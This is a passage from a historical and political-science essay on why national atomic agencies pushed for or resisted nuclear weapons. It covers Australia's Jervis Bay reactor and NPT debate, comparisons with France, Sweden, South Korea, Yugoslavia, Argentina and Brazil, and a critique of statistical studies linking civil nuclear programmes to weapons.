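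John Gorton became prime minister in January 1968, after Holt disappeared while swimming. Gorton had called for some form of Australian nuclear defence as early as 1957. Baxter finally had a sympathetic prime minister, but this support had a narrow base. Lachlan Clohesy and Phillip Deery, in *The Prime Minister and the Bomb*, describe an informal coalition of scientists and discontented members on the fringes of the governing Liberal Party.

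Within months the government had to decide whether to sign the NPT. The Australian Atomic Energy Commission's *Paper by AAEC* (1968) set out what the country could build if it stayed outside the treaty, with a lead time of at least seven years:

| Use of the reactor | Capital cost | Weapon-grade plutonium a year | Yearly cost, less electricity sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly electricity | A$75 million | 26 kg, enough for three bombs | A$346,000 |
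| Mainly plutonium | A$100 million | 240 kg, enough for thirty bombs | A$13 million |

The plutonium for one bomb would therefore cost about A$106,000 in the first case but more than A$430,000 in the second, presumably because the reactor would have less electricity to sell. Unlike Bhabha in his 1964 radio talk, the AAEC included the cost of the plants. But these prices covered only bomb material, and a weapon also needed a design, a factory and a means of delivery.

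Australia's Treasury challenged the AAEC on this point. *Note by Plimsoll on Defence Committee Meeting* (Plimsoll, 1968) records a discussion among the most senior officials on 7 March. James Plimsoll, by then the head of External Affairs, argued for the treaty. Baxter said inspectors might spy for foreign manufacturers, and cheap methods of making weapons might soon be available to countries outside the treaty. Henry Bland, the head of the Defence Department, preferred to accept the treaty for only ten years. Richard Randall, the head of the Treasury, expected a weapons programme to be expensive. Besides delivery systems, Australia might have to pay for special defences for its cities, because having nuclear weapons would make it a more important target. John Bunting, another senior official, thought the effect on the American alliance should override everything else.

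Plimsoll wrote the note and gave his own arguments the most space, but other documents confirm the division. His colleague Malcolm Booker had already questioned whether Australia had a real weapons option. In *Minute from Booker to Anderson*, he wrote that distance would probably make anything less than an intercontinental missile ineffective, and that intercontinental missiles might be cripplingly expensive.

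The Defence Department was also divided. Its joint planning committee had concluded in February that Australia should be prepared to sign. The Nautilus Institute's *Australian nuclear weapons* accuses Baxter and the physicist Ernest Titterton of exploiting their ministers' ignorance of nuclear technology. If so, the advantage was limited, because Randall and Booker could ask about missiles and city defences without being physicists.

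### Jervis Bay

In October 1969 Gorton announced that Australia would build a 500-megawatt power reactor at Jervis Bay, on the coast south of Sydney. Bidders had to offer a natural-uranium reactor or include an enrichment plant, so that Australia would not depend on foreign fuel. Either option would also have brought the country closer to a bomb. In a newspaper interview thirty years later, Gorton said of the reactor that "if you decided later on, it could make an atomic bomb".

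By mid-1969 most of the cabinet opposed the NPT, but Gorton's government signed it in February 1970, partly because the AAEC had changed its advice. Shann reported in *Note from Shann to Booker* that the commission strongly favoured signing, and that its members thought this would help negotiations over tenders for Jervis Bay. The United States had also given assurances that the treaty would still allow Australia to enrich uranium. Walsh writes that signing before the treaty came into force did not bind Australia until it ratified, so Gorton could sign and keep the weapons option open for a while. By then the commission seems to have been concerned first with its reactor, which it needed for a power industry as much as for weapons.

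Gorton lost the leadership of his party in March 1971. His successor, William McMahon, who had been treasurer and then foreign minister, supported the NPT and doubted the case for nuclear expansion. He shelved the Jervis Bay reactor that year, citing its cost and the treaty.

Baxter's handling of the contract may also have contributed. *Record by Cumes of Conversation with Timbs* (Cumes 1971), a foreign ministry official's account of a lunch that July, records complaints by Maurice Timbs, another member of the AAEC, that Baxter had arranged for the British bid to win and had dismissed the American one without serious consideration. Timbs said that ministers postponed the project for a year after he exposed this, and that they wanted to end Baxter's appointment by the following February. Timbs was hostile to Baxter and was discussing possible successors to him, but his account shows that Baxter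 had lost the support of at least one of his own commissioners.

Baxter and Timbs also disagreed about ratifying the treaty. In March 1971 Baxter warned that it could damage an enrichment industry that might become Australia's largest exporter by 2000. Timbs thought that the United States would oppose an Australian enrichment plant unless Australia ratified it. Baxter had also lost his most senior ally at Defence when Arthur Tange, a former head of External Affairs who supported ratification, replaced Bland.

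The Labor Party under Gough Whitlam won the election of December 1972. It ratified the treaty in early 1973 and cancelled Jervis Bay. Neither India's nuclear explosion in 1974 nor the Liberals' return to office in 1975 changed this policy.

Walsh sees Australian policy mainly as a contest between departments, in which the military and the AAEC pushed for nuclear weapons and the Treasury and External Affairs resisted. He notes that Australia made some of its most persistent efforts to obtain the weapons in 1956–61, when it was relatively secure, and ratified the NPT after its security had worsened. Hymans gives more weight to the leaders and how they saw their country. In his view, Menzies feared Asian communism and thought Australia needed protection, Gorton shared the fear but trusted Australia's own strength, and Whitlam also trusted that strength but did not share the fear.

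Hymans's explanation fits the timing better, because Baxter wanted a weapons option under Menzies, Holt, Gorton and McMahon but made real progress only under Gorton. The departments mattered most when ministers were undecided, as they were over the treaty in 1968.

### Why one lobby won

| | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Agency autonomy | No supervising ministry; money for five years at a time | Part of the national development minister's responsibilities; cabinet approval for each reactor |
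| Military allies | Defence ministry paid for a plutonium reactor | Air force first wanted British bombs; Defence later split over the treaty |
| Finance ministry | Usual financial controls did not apply | Treasury disputed the cost of weapons |
| Political leaders | Frequent changes, but Gaillard and de Gaulle both supported the programme | Gorton's successors stopped the project |
| Alliance protection | NATO member, shut out of the Anglo-American nuclear partnership | Officials feared that staying outside the NPT would damage the American alliance |

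A change of leader had opposite effects in the two countries. The CEA already had funding and was building its reactors, so a prime minister who did not want a bomb would have had to stop work already under way. Mendès-France found it easier to let the research continue. The AAEC needed a new cabinet decision before it could start building, and McMahon could stop it by declining to sign a contract. Gaillard's support in 1952 therefore helped the CEA more than Gorton's support in 1969 helped the AAEC, although Gorton was prime minister at the time and Gaillard was not.

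Alliance protection is harder to compare. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016), who explain the spread of nuclear weapons by states' security interests, class France as a close ally of a nuclear power, along with Japan, South Korea and West Germany. Only France built a bomb, so a close alliance does not always prevent one. But the CEA made its main choices in 1951–52, when no treaty required France to renounce nuclear weapons. By 1968 the United States was asking Australia to renounce them, and Australian officials thought a refusal might end American nuclear cooperation.

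France and Australia differed in too many ways for a comparison to establish which difference mattered most. France also faced a Soviet army in central Europe and was fighting colonial wars, while Australia was an island with no nuclear-armed neighbour. The Australian government might have refused to build a bomb even if Baxter had had Guillaumat's freedom and money. Baxter's failure does show that an agency head's expertise and persistence are not enough.

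Changes within each country are better evidence than the contrast between the two. When McMahon replaced Gorton, Baxter was still running the AAEC and Australia's allies and enemies were much the same, so the change of prime minister is the most likely reason the Jervis Bay project stopped when it did. In France, plutonium production went ahead under a series of prime ministers while Guillaumat remained in his post. The CEA's independence is a good explanation for that, but France did not order a bomb until the CEA's former sponsor became prime minister.

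## How foreign ties and economic interests can turn an agency against weapons

By early 1970 the Australian Atomic Energy Commission wanted its government to sign the NPT because it expected this to help it buy a reactor. An agency that relies on other countries for fuel, equipment and training may lose all three if its government seeks a bomb, so it can have a strong interest in avoiding weapons even if its staff have no moral objection to them.

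### Agencies with something to lose

Sagan's domestic politics model explains how agencies become weapons lobbies, but he later described the opposite case with Steven Miller. In *Alternative nuclear futures*, Miller and Sagan (2010) expect the managers of a successful nuclear power business to want strong ties with foreign suppliers, lenders and regulators, and therefore to cooperate with the rules against the spread of weapons. The managers of a struggling business may instead support a secret weapons project to justify their budgets and prestige. So even people who want fewer countries to build nuclear power stations should hope that the countries that build them run them well.

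Miller and Sagan contrast Japan and South Korea, whose governments kept close ties to world markets, with India, where they think the agency's poor record of producing electricity encouraged it to lobby for nuclear tests. A poor record cannot explain Bhabha's campaign of 1964, when India had no power reactors. It could better explain the 1974 explosion, but pursuing an explosive may also have worsened the record. Canada ended its nuclear aid after the explosion, which made it harder for the agency to build power stations.

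### What a cut-off would cost

Foreign ties give outsiders leverage because few countries supply reactors and fuel, as Nicholas Miller explains. In 2017, 31 countries had operating nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Firms from five countries designed and built most of the world's power reactors. Those five countries, and 11 of the 12 that made fuel rods, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require safeguards on what they export. A country with light-water reactors can enrich its own uranium, which will arouse suspicion, or keep importing fuel that its suppliers may cut off.

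Sweden became dependent in this way even though its planners had designed the nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for weapons. The programme would mainly generate energy, with plutonium as a by-product. By the early 1960s this plan had run into two difficulties. The reactors used heavy water from the United States, and making weapons plutonium in them would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. By 1960 the United States also had an official policy of discouraging a Swedish bomb. The second difficulty was that Sweden needed a reprocessing plant, but its energy programme was too small to justify one on civil grounds until 1975.

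In 1963, officials in the energy programme worked out that light-water reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper than heavy-water reactors running on natural uranium. Light-water reactors would also produce plutonium less suitable for bombs, need American fuel and bring American inspectors. They were cheaper partly because the United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose them.

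Miller draws on the historian Thomas Jonter, who concluded that combining the two programmes had made Sweden dependent on American technology and given the United States a way to restrain it. Both accept that Sweden had other reasons for giving up the bomb. Officials in the energy programme only had to prefer cheap electricity for this dependence to develop, and did not have to oppose nuclear weapons. The French engineers at Marcoule, by contrast, had put plutonium first.

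In Japan, by contrast, industry officials objected openly. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, they opposed even considering a Japanese weapon because the discussion might harm their plans to reprocess used fuel. But reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in weapons, so the same commercial interest also helped preserve Japan's option to build a bomb.

The evidence from Taiwan concerns the government as a whole. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over the country's nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

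### South Korea under pressure

South Korea's leaders considered building a bomb in the early 1970s. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. The government ratified the NPT in 1975. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, emphasises that South Korea risked losing much more than electricity. The economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, and its exporters depended mainly on American and Japanese loans, investors and customers.

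In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) is less impressed by the American success with South Korea. He points out that the state of the country's nuclear programme made it an easy target, that a new scare followed during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and that safeguards violations continued into the early 1980s. But he still regards economic and technological dependence as a protector's best lever over an ally. Threatening to withdraw troops instead gives the ally another reason to want a bomb.

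Little of this evidence concerns what South Korea's nuclear scientists wanted. Lanoszka describes a 1977 meeting at which the American ambassador discussed with officials and scientists how to prevent a Korean weapons effort. One nuclear scientist suggested that the United States give South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella policy" as Japan. This baffled the ambassador, because South Korea already had American protection and nuclear weapons on its soil. The scientist was asking for reassurance rather than a weapons project, but his colleagues may not have shared his view. The known pressure for restraint came mainly from abroad, and the president's government gave in to it.

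### Where the threat failed

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had power programmes. Miller explains that the threat of a cut-off was weak or absent in each case. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. South Africa did face sanctions, but its leaders believed these also punished apartheid and would continue even if the weapons programme stopped. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy aims seemed more important.

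The successful cases, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, were also all allies or friends of the United States, which made them more likely to respond to its pressure. Miller calls them easy cases for his argument and uses them to check whether it is plausible.

American leverage over nuclear supplies has also declined. In 2017 only four of the 60 or so reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, and Russia dominated the market. Miller thinks the United States could use its influence over trade, finance and military aid instead. Penalties in these areas might sway a government, but because they would fall on the whole country, they would give the atomic agency less reason of its own to object to a bomb.

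### Tito's scientists

Foreign ties may also affect whether a state can build a bomb. A weapons programme needs talented people to spend years on secret work, and Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that foreign training can make these people harder for a government to control. He borrows three terms from the economist Albert Hirschman for how people respond to an organisation: loyalty (accepting it as it is), voice (complaining) and exit (leaving).

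Scientists with an international reputation have more to lose by staying loyal to a weapons program, because they cannot publish secret work and many of their colleagues abroad disapprove of it. They can object more safely, since well-known foreign friends may protect them from punishment, and they can leave more easily once foreign laboratories know their work.

Hymans tests the argument on Yugoslavia under Communist leader Josip Broz Tito, who received nuclear help from both sides in the Cold War. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build a 6.5-megawatt research reactor at Vinča, in Serbia, and gave Yugoslavia unconditional ownership of the fuel. The United States offered another reactor and $150,000 in equipment for separating small amounts of plutonium. Norwegians began teaching reprocessing in 1962, and the staff at Vinča extracted their first plutonium in 1966. A 1964 official American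 estimate listed Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to.

But the programme was already losing its best people. During the 1950s, 440 Yugoslav scientists received specialised training abroad. Most returned, but many of the most talented did not. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led one of the country's three nuclear institutes in the programme's first decade had resigned, and four of them had left the country. The seventh resigned and left in 1964.

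One of these men, Stevan Dedijer, had been the top administrator at Vinča. He lost the job after his brother refused to condemn a prominent critic of one-party rule. He then published articles in the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* arguing that science could not flourish without democracy and attacking the nuclear weapons ambitions of developing countries. The authorities took away his passport. Dedijer was able to emigrate in 1961, after the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and others campaigned for him and Sweden's prime minister appealed directly to Tito.

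Ivan Supek, who founded the institute in Zagreb, stayed and spoke out. He persuaded the government to let the institute work on theoretical physics, to protect its scientists from demands to help build a bomb. In 1956 he opposed importing the Soviet reactors. He built his reputation abroad so that Aleksandar Ranković, the secret police chief who also ran the nuclear commission, would find it hard to remove him. Supek lost the directorship in 1958 but kept a seat on the commission's scientific council until 1962.

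Both sides in the argument over foreign training can cite Dragoslav Popović's career. While working in Norway, he published a uranium-235 measurement that the nuclear powers had kept secret, and critics have presented him as an example of careless foreign aid. He turned down a permanent job there and went home. But in 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and he helped bring Yugoslavia into one of the earliest safeguards agreements.

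A few weeks after India's explosion in 1974, Tito ordered his military and scientific leaders to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, then acting director in Zagreb, thought the order was megalomania or, more likely, a bluff. Within a month he left for a research post he had already arranged at a naval laboratory in Washington. The project had made essentially no progress when Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

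### How much foreign training explains

Hymans concedes that bad management was the main reason for the programme's failure, but he argues that foreign ties made the decline faster and harder to reverse. This is plausible for the senior scientists. Political quarrels drove out Dedijer and others, but their foreign contacts gave them somewhere to go.

The evidence is weaker for the mass departures of the late 1960s. Yugoslavia opened its borders to emigration around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966. Many scientists were therefore leaving a programme that the government was already abandoning. In 1968 French visitors found that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. By 1970 a third of the country's most qualified metallurgists were also abroad, and nuclear cooperation had little to do with their departure.

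Tito's commitment also wavered. In 1961 an order, apparently from him, stopped discussions about a reactor to make weapon-grade plutonium, and Hymans does not attribute the order to the scientists' resistance. Some of the evidence of that resistance also comes from the scientists' own interviews and memoirs decades later, when having opposed a bomb was something to be proud of.

India is the obvious counterexample, since it sent many scientists to American laboratories and still exploded a nuclear device. Hymans replies that India had enough scientists to withstand the losses and ran its programme unusually well. Pakistan is harder to explain. By Hymans's argument, Munir Ahmad Khan's years at Argonne and the IAEA should have made him reluctant to pursue weapons, but he went home to lead the weapons programme. Usmani did leave for the United Nations, but the programme continued without him.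 Hymans discusses only A. Q. Khan, and blames his Dutch employers for ignoring their own security rules. That does not explain Munir Khan, whose foreign training and employment were entirely open.

Hymans's case study of Yugoslavia shows that a country's reactors and trained staff can be a poor guide to what it can build. He does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without foreign help, or that every country would have had the same experience.

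### Governments that want trade and loans

A nuclear programme can also lose out to other groups that want its funding. Solingen argues that a country's nuclear policy depends heavily on which economic interests its government represents. One kind of governing coalition draws support from exporters, banks, finance ministries and skilled professionals, and wants foreign trade, loans and investment. The other draws support from firms that compete with imports, state employees, nationalist or religious movements, and sometimes the armed forces.

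A government pursuing economic reform has two reasons to give up nuclear ambitions. Since the 1970s, a state that refuses full inspections has found it harder to obtain foreign technology and capital. At home, a large nuclear programme is one of the costly state enterprises that reformers want to shrink, and cutting it saves money and weakens officials and industries that oppose the reforms. The atomic agency's goals may not change, but the government will no longer fund them.

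Solingen calls this a pattern, not an infallible rule, and India fits it only in part. In 1994 she noted that the Bharatiya Janata Party wanted to ban foreign loans and imports and to build nuclear weapons. Four years later it carried out nuclear tests. But Narasimha Rao also prepared for a test, in 1995, although she credited his government with a much stronger attempt at economic liberalisation than earlier ones. American objections stopped him, and perhaps his need for foreign investment made him more sensitive to them.

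### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil invested billions of dollars in nuclear programmes in the 1970s while staying outside the NPT. According to Solingen, these programmes were among the hardest hit when both governments cut back the state in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

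Dependence on foreign suppliers does not explain well why Argentina joined before Brazil. Solingen's *Macropolitical consensus and lateral autonomy in industrial policy* found that Argentina gave its own private firms a large part in its nuclear industry, whereas Brazil created state enterprises and imported equipment. If fear of losing foreign supplies had been the main influence, Brazil should have joined first.

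The economic explanation also has a timing problem. The two countries began cooperating on nuclear matters in 1980, when both were military dictatorships. Solingen uses this as evidence that nuclear restraint does not require democracy. But the cooperation began before most of the spending cuts, so economic reform explains the smaller programmes and the later treaty commitments better than the first agreement.

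In Brazil, a contest within the armed forces also mattered. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that some officers favoured developing nuclear weapons one day but won little political support. From the 1970s the navy won control of the programme's resources. It had as much to gain from a large nuclear budget as any weapons laboratory, but it argued against weapons because it wanted to spend the money on reactors to power submarines.

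Scholars disagree about whether Argentina had a bomb project to restrain. Solingen writes that both countries nurtured weapons capabilities for more than two decades, and Nicholas Miller uses data that class Argentina as having pursued weapons. But Hymans argued in 2001 that Argentina never wanted the bomb and that the United States had misread its intentions. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* similarly argues that both countries saw nuclear technology as a route to modernisation and not only as a security matter. If Hymans is right, the reforms in Argentina reduced an expensive civil programme and ended foreign doubts about its purpose, but did not defeat a weapons lobby.

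### When each interest wins

The same agency can have reasons to want a bomb and reasons to avoid one. Three conditions appear to affect which are stronger:

| Condition | Favours pressing for weapons | Favours resisting them |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The agency can make its own fuel and plutonium, as in France | It must keep buying fuel abroad, as in Taiwan |
| Mission | It can build up plutonium without having to sell electricity, as at Trombay in 1964 | It has a business to protect, as in Japan |
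| Scrutiny | Only the head of government sees its plans, as in India under Nehru | Other ministries can challenge its costs and purposes, as in Australia |

Dependence on foreign suppliers restrains an agency only if it extends to everything the agency values. Bhabha could accept inspectors at the Tarapur power plant because they had no access to the CIRUS reactor. The United States closed much of this loophole in 1978 by refusing nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

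Suppliers can also overuse their leverage, because an agency that complies to keep its deliveries has a reason to become self-sufficient once suppliers stop them. Miller and Sagan warn that countries that do not trust their fuel suppliers are more likely to build their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. France had earlier responded to a lack of suppliers by building the reactors that made the plutonium for its bombs.

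A research mission can turn an agency toward weapons or against them, depending on whether its scientists work on bomb materials in secret or on problems they can publish. At Trombay, research provided a plutonium stock and a team of bomb designers. In Zagreb, Supek chose theoretical physics because it was of little use to a bomb project, and he kept his staff in touch with colleagues abroad.

Outsiders who scrutinise an agency restrain it only if they are sceptical of weapons. Australia's Treasury was sceptical, but Bhutto in Pakistan was not.

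## What the statistical studies show about civil nuclear programmes and weapons

Historians mostly choose countries where somebody wanted a bomb, so histories of single countries cannot show how often civil nuclear programmes lead to weapons. Statistical studies compare those countries with all the others, but their results depend on what they count. States that received more civil nuclear help from abroad were more likely to start weapons programmes, while states with nuclear power stations were not clearly more likely to do so. None of these studies measured what atomic agencies asked their governments to do.

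These studies usually use the country-year as their unit, so India in 1963 and India in 1964 are separate observations. The researcher records whether the state began to pursue nuclear weapons that year, then looks for conditions that were more common shortly before states began. Pursuit means taking important steps towards weapons, such as making a cabinet-level decision or working on technology with no other use. Only considering the idea does not count.

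The dates of weapons programmes come from published lists, which often disagree. The political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way date Iraq's programme from 1982, while Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke date it from 1973. Jo and Gartzke also count Sweden and Yugoslavia, which Singh and Way leave out.

### Help from abroad

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one government promised another nuclear technology, material or knowledge for peaceful purposes. He found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training and research reactors, which suppliers usually considered harmless, raised the risk.

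Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, gives detailed estimates from an earlier version of the analysis. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the "hazard", the chance at any given time that a state without a weapons programme will start one. Each additional agreement raised the hazard by 11 per cent. A lasting rivalry with another state raised it by 868 per cent, to nearly ten times its previous level. About 21 additional agreements would match the effect of one rivalry.

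The effect of successive agreements accumulates, however. Argentina had received 15 by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when Singh and Way date the start of its weapons programme. Fuhrmann says the eight additional agreements raised its hazard by 88 per cent, which is 11 per cent for each. But the increases in a Cox model multiply, so the correct figure is about 130 per cent.

The number of agreements is a crude measure of help, because an agreement to train scientists counts as much as one to supply a reactor. In Fuhrmann's data, Luxembourg received 63 agreements and India only 39. Luxembourg's total presumably comes from agreements that covered the whole European Community. Pakistan and South Africa, which both built bombs, are not among the top thirty recipients.

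The result also depends on which countries Fuhrmann compares. When he accounted for no other factors, each agreement raised the hazard by less than 2 per cent. The 11 per cent estimate comes from comparing countries of similar wealth, industry and security. That comparison may be justified, because rich American allies such as Belgium and Canada signed many agreements and had less reason to want a bomb. The estimate is also fairly uncertain. With Singh and Way's dates, it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, it is 12 per cent and significant at the stricter 5 per cent level.

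Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*. Matthew Kroenig had already reached a different conclusion about which states succeed in getting the bomb. He found that sensitive help, such as bomb designs, weapon-grade material, or assistance with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, made success more likely, but ordinary civil aid made no clear difference. Fuhrmann suggests that Kroenig found no clear effect from civil aid because he recorded only whether a state had ever received help with a reactor, not how much help it had accumulated.

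Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the technical aid that the IAEA gives member states in return for a promise not to seek weapons. Using projects since 1972, they found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were significantly more likely to seek weapons. They reason that such aid makes a weapons programme cheaper. But only seven states have started one since 1972 by Singh and Way's dates, or eight with Syria, which Way added later.

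### Power stations

Nicholas Miller asked a narrower question, whether states with nuclear power programmes were more likely to start pursuing weapons. He covered 1954 to 2000 and compared each year's reactors with the next year's weapons decisions. He reports percentages, and multiplying them by the number of country-years gives the number of starts behind each one:

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting pursuit | Number of starts |
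|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 592 | 0.17% | about 1 |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | about 14 |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | about 4 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | about 11 |

States with an operating reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than states without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, states with power programmes were two and a half times as likely to start. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

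Both comparisons use the same fifteen or so weapons programme starts, and reclassifying one country can reverse the result of the first. Argentina is the only country counted as having an operating reactor when it started, and Hymans has argued that Argentina never wanted a bomb. Pakistan's Karachi reactor first ran in August 1971, five months before Bhutto's meeting at Multan, but Miller counts it as operating only from December 1972. If he had used the earlier date, there would be two starts with an operating reactor and thirteen without. The yearly chances of a start would then be 0.34 and 0.23 per cent, so countries with operating reactors would appear more likely to start a weapons programme, not less.

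The second comparison is fragile too. Iran began building a power reactor in 1975 but had suspended the work by the time it started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. When Miller left Iran out, the estimated effect of having a power programme shrank by about a quarter, and the result no longer came close to statistical significance.

The thousands of country-years therefore make the data look richer than they are, because the precision of a comparison between two groups depends mainly on the number of starts in each. With only fifteen starts, the rough 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is wide. It runs from a tenth to five times the risk of other states for states with an operating reactor, and from 0.8 to 8 times if reactors under construction count. By a similar approximation, a researcher would need about 90 starts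 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that power programmes doubled the risk.

Miller also ran nine regressions, which estimate the effect of a power programme while holding other conditions constant. He measured power programmes by whether a state had a reactor operating or under construction, whether it had one operating, and how many it had operating. For each measure, he ran one regression that allowed only for the passage of time, a second that added wealth and industrial capacity, and a third that also added political conditions such as rivalries, alliances, trade and democracy. In seven of the nine, states with power programmes were less likely to start pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was significant at the 5 per cent level.

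Miller's broadest measure of a civil nuclear programme, having a reactor operating or under construction, gave the largest positive estimate. States with such a reactor had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year before Miller allowed for wealth and industry, and 1.4 times the odds afterwards. Industrial development multiplied the odds by more than seven.

Miller concedes that so few starts make an effect hard to detect, but says he would worry more if his estimates were large, positive and uncertain. Most are small and negative. This is a good answer to the claim that power stations usually lead to bombs. He also lists 28 countries that had power programmes and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009, against only five that pursued weapons after beginning a power programme. But his conclusion that the overall effect is "near-zero" goes further than the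 data allow. His tests could easily miss a real increase of 40 per cent in the odds, or even a doubling.

### States already seeking weapons

A civil programme might also affect whether a state that wants a bomb succeeds in building one. Miller counts 17 weapons programmes since 1954. Four of the nine states with power programmes acquired nuclear weapons, as did three of the eight without. North Korea is among the eight, although a foreign consortium briefly worked on power reactors there in 2002–03. Counting it as a state with a power programme changes the success rates to five out of ten and two out of seven, which would suggest that power programmes help. There are too few cases to tell whether they do.

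Miller suggests that power programmes help states technically but also expose them to detection and sanctions. To test the claim about detection, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 4 of the 27 assessments of countries with a power programme (14.8 per cent), and in 17 of the 33 assessments of countries without one (51.5 per cent).

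However, analysts judged about a third of the weapons programmes correctly both in states that had or were building power reactors and in states that did neither. They overestimated 13 of the 27 programmes in the first group and 5 of the 33 in the second. Reactors seem to have made the analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because governments choose which assessments to declassify and an agency may be reluctant to release its worst mistakes.

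The sanctions figures support the same conclusion. Between 1945 and 2000, states pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of country-years if they had a nuclear power programme and 8.9 per cent if they did not. The difference remained after Miller controlled for whether the state was an American ally or adversary, and for the tougher American laws of the late 1970s.

These figures support Miller's account of what happens once a state is seeking weapons. They cannot show that fear of detection or sanctions kept other states from seeking them, because both comparisons include only states that were already doing so. Miller supports that claim with the cases of Japan and Sweden, where dependence on foreign nuclear supplies gave officials a reason for restraint.

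### Which way the influence runs

Even a strong link between civil programmes and weapons would not prove that the programmes led to the weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb may seek a reactor for that reason. Fuhrmann's results suggest that this reverse causation happens, since he found that states already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology.

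To deal with this problem, he used other conditions, including energy demand, oil prices and whether the state had a superpower rival, to predict how many agreements each state would have received. He then used the predicted number instead of the actual one to explain weapons programmes, and reports that the link remained. The method works only if some of these conditions affect weapons decisions solely through nuclear aid. Having a superpower rival fails that test because it directly gives a state a reason to want a bomb. Miller's one-year gap between reactors and weapons decisions is a simpler precaution, but governments can plan much further ahead. Sweden designed its energy programme with weapons in mind more than a decade before its planners had to choose a type of reactor.

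Confounding is a different problem, in which something else causes both the civil programme and the pursuit of weapons. One example is industrial wealth, because rich countries can afford both, and Miller's estimate fell by half or more once he controlled for it. Another is foreign policy. Fuhrmann found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that governments give nuclear help for strategic reasons, favouring their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A dangerous neighbour may therefore be the reason a state both receives a reactor from a friendly power and wants a bomb. Researchers can control for recorded rivalries and disputes, but they have no yearly measure of how much a leader such as Bhutto wanted a bomb.

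Controlling for the consequences of a civil programme can also distort a result, a problem called post-treatment bias. If a programme trains engineers who make a bomb easier to build, comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers removes part of the effect the study was meant to find. To avoid this, Miller left cooperation agreements, sensitive aid, nuclear resources and NPT membership out of his main regressions. His conclusions did not change when he added treaty membership and other measures of nuclear capacity as a check.

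Fuhrmann took the opposite approach in some of his models. When he controlled for treaty membership and sensitive aid, the effect of each agreement fell from about 11 per cent to about 9. The controls may have removed confounding or part of the effect itself. Statistics alone cannot show which, because the answer depends on whether civil cooperation led states to join the treaty and obtain sensitive technology, or whether other causes lay behind all three.

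### Agencies without power stations

Miller deliberately left out research reactors. Current policy debates concern power stations, he explains, and countries such as Denmark, Greece and Peru had research reactors but never built power stations. He adds that a test of all nuclear knowledge would be nearly circular, because nobody can build a bomb without some. These are good reasons for his question, but an atomic agency can lobby for weapons long before it has a power station. Comparing his data with the histories of five countries shows how much difference this makes:

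| Country | Who pressed for weapons or explosives | Power programme before pursuit, in Miller's data |
|---|---|---|
| India | The agency's head, and later its scientists | Yes |
| France | The agency's leaders, with political allies | No |
| South Africa | The atomic board | No |
| Australia | The agency's head, and separately the air force | No |
| Pakistan | Mainly Bhutto and diplomats | Yes |

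In three of the four countries where the agency pressed for weapons or explosives, Miller's data show no power programme when pursuit began. They show one in Pakistan, where the agency's chairman put electricity first. The French agency was designing reactors for plutonium before anyone proposed attaching generators, and Australia never built its reactor at Jervis Bay. If lobbying by these agencies helped to start weapons programmes, it raised the figure for weapons pursuit among countries without power programmes and made power stations look safer by comparison. Miller's result is therefore weak evidence against Sagan's domestic politics model, even though Miller gives pressure from the nuclear establishment as one reason to expect a link between power programmes and weapons.

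The gap also helps explain why Miller and Fuhrmann disagree. According to Miller, Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) found that nuclear power agreements made countries more likely to pursue weapons. Miller objects that more than twenty of the countries that signed such agreements never began building a power reactor. But his list includes Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries he classes as having pursued weapons without a power programme. If these five signed before they began pursuing weapons, they count as evidence for a link between nuclear power and weapons in Fuhrmann's data and against one in Miller's.

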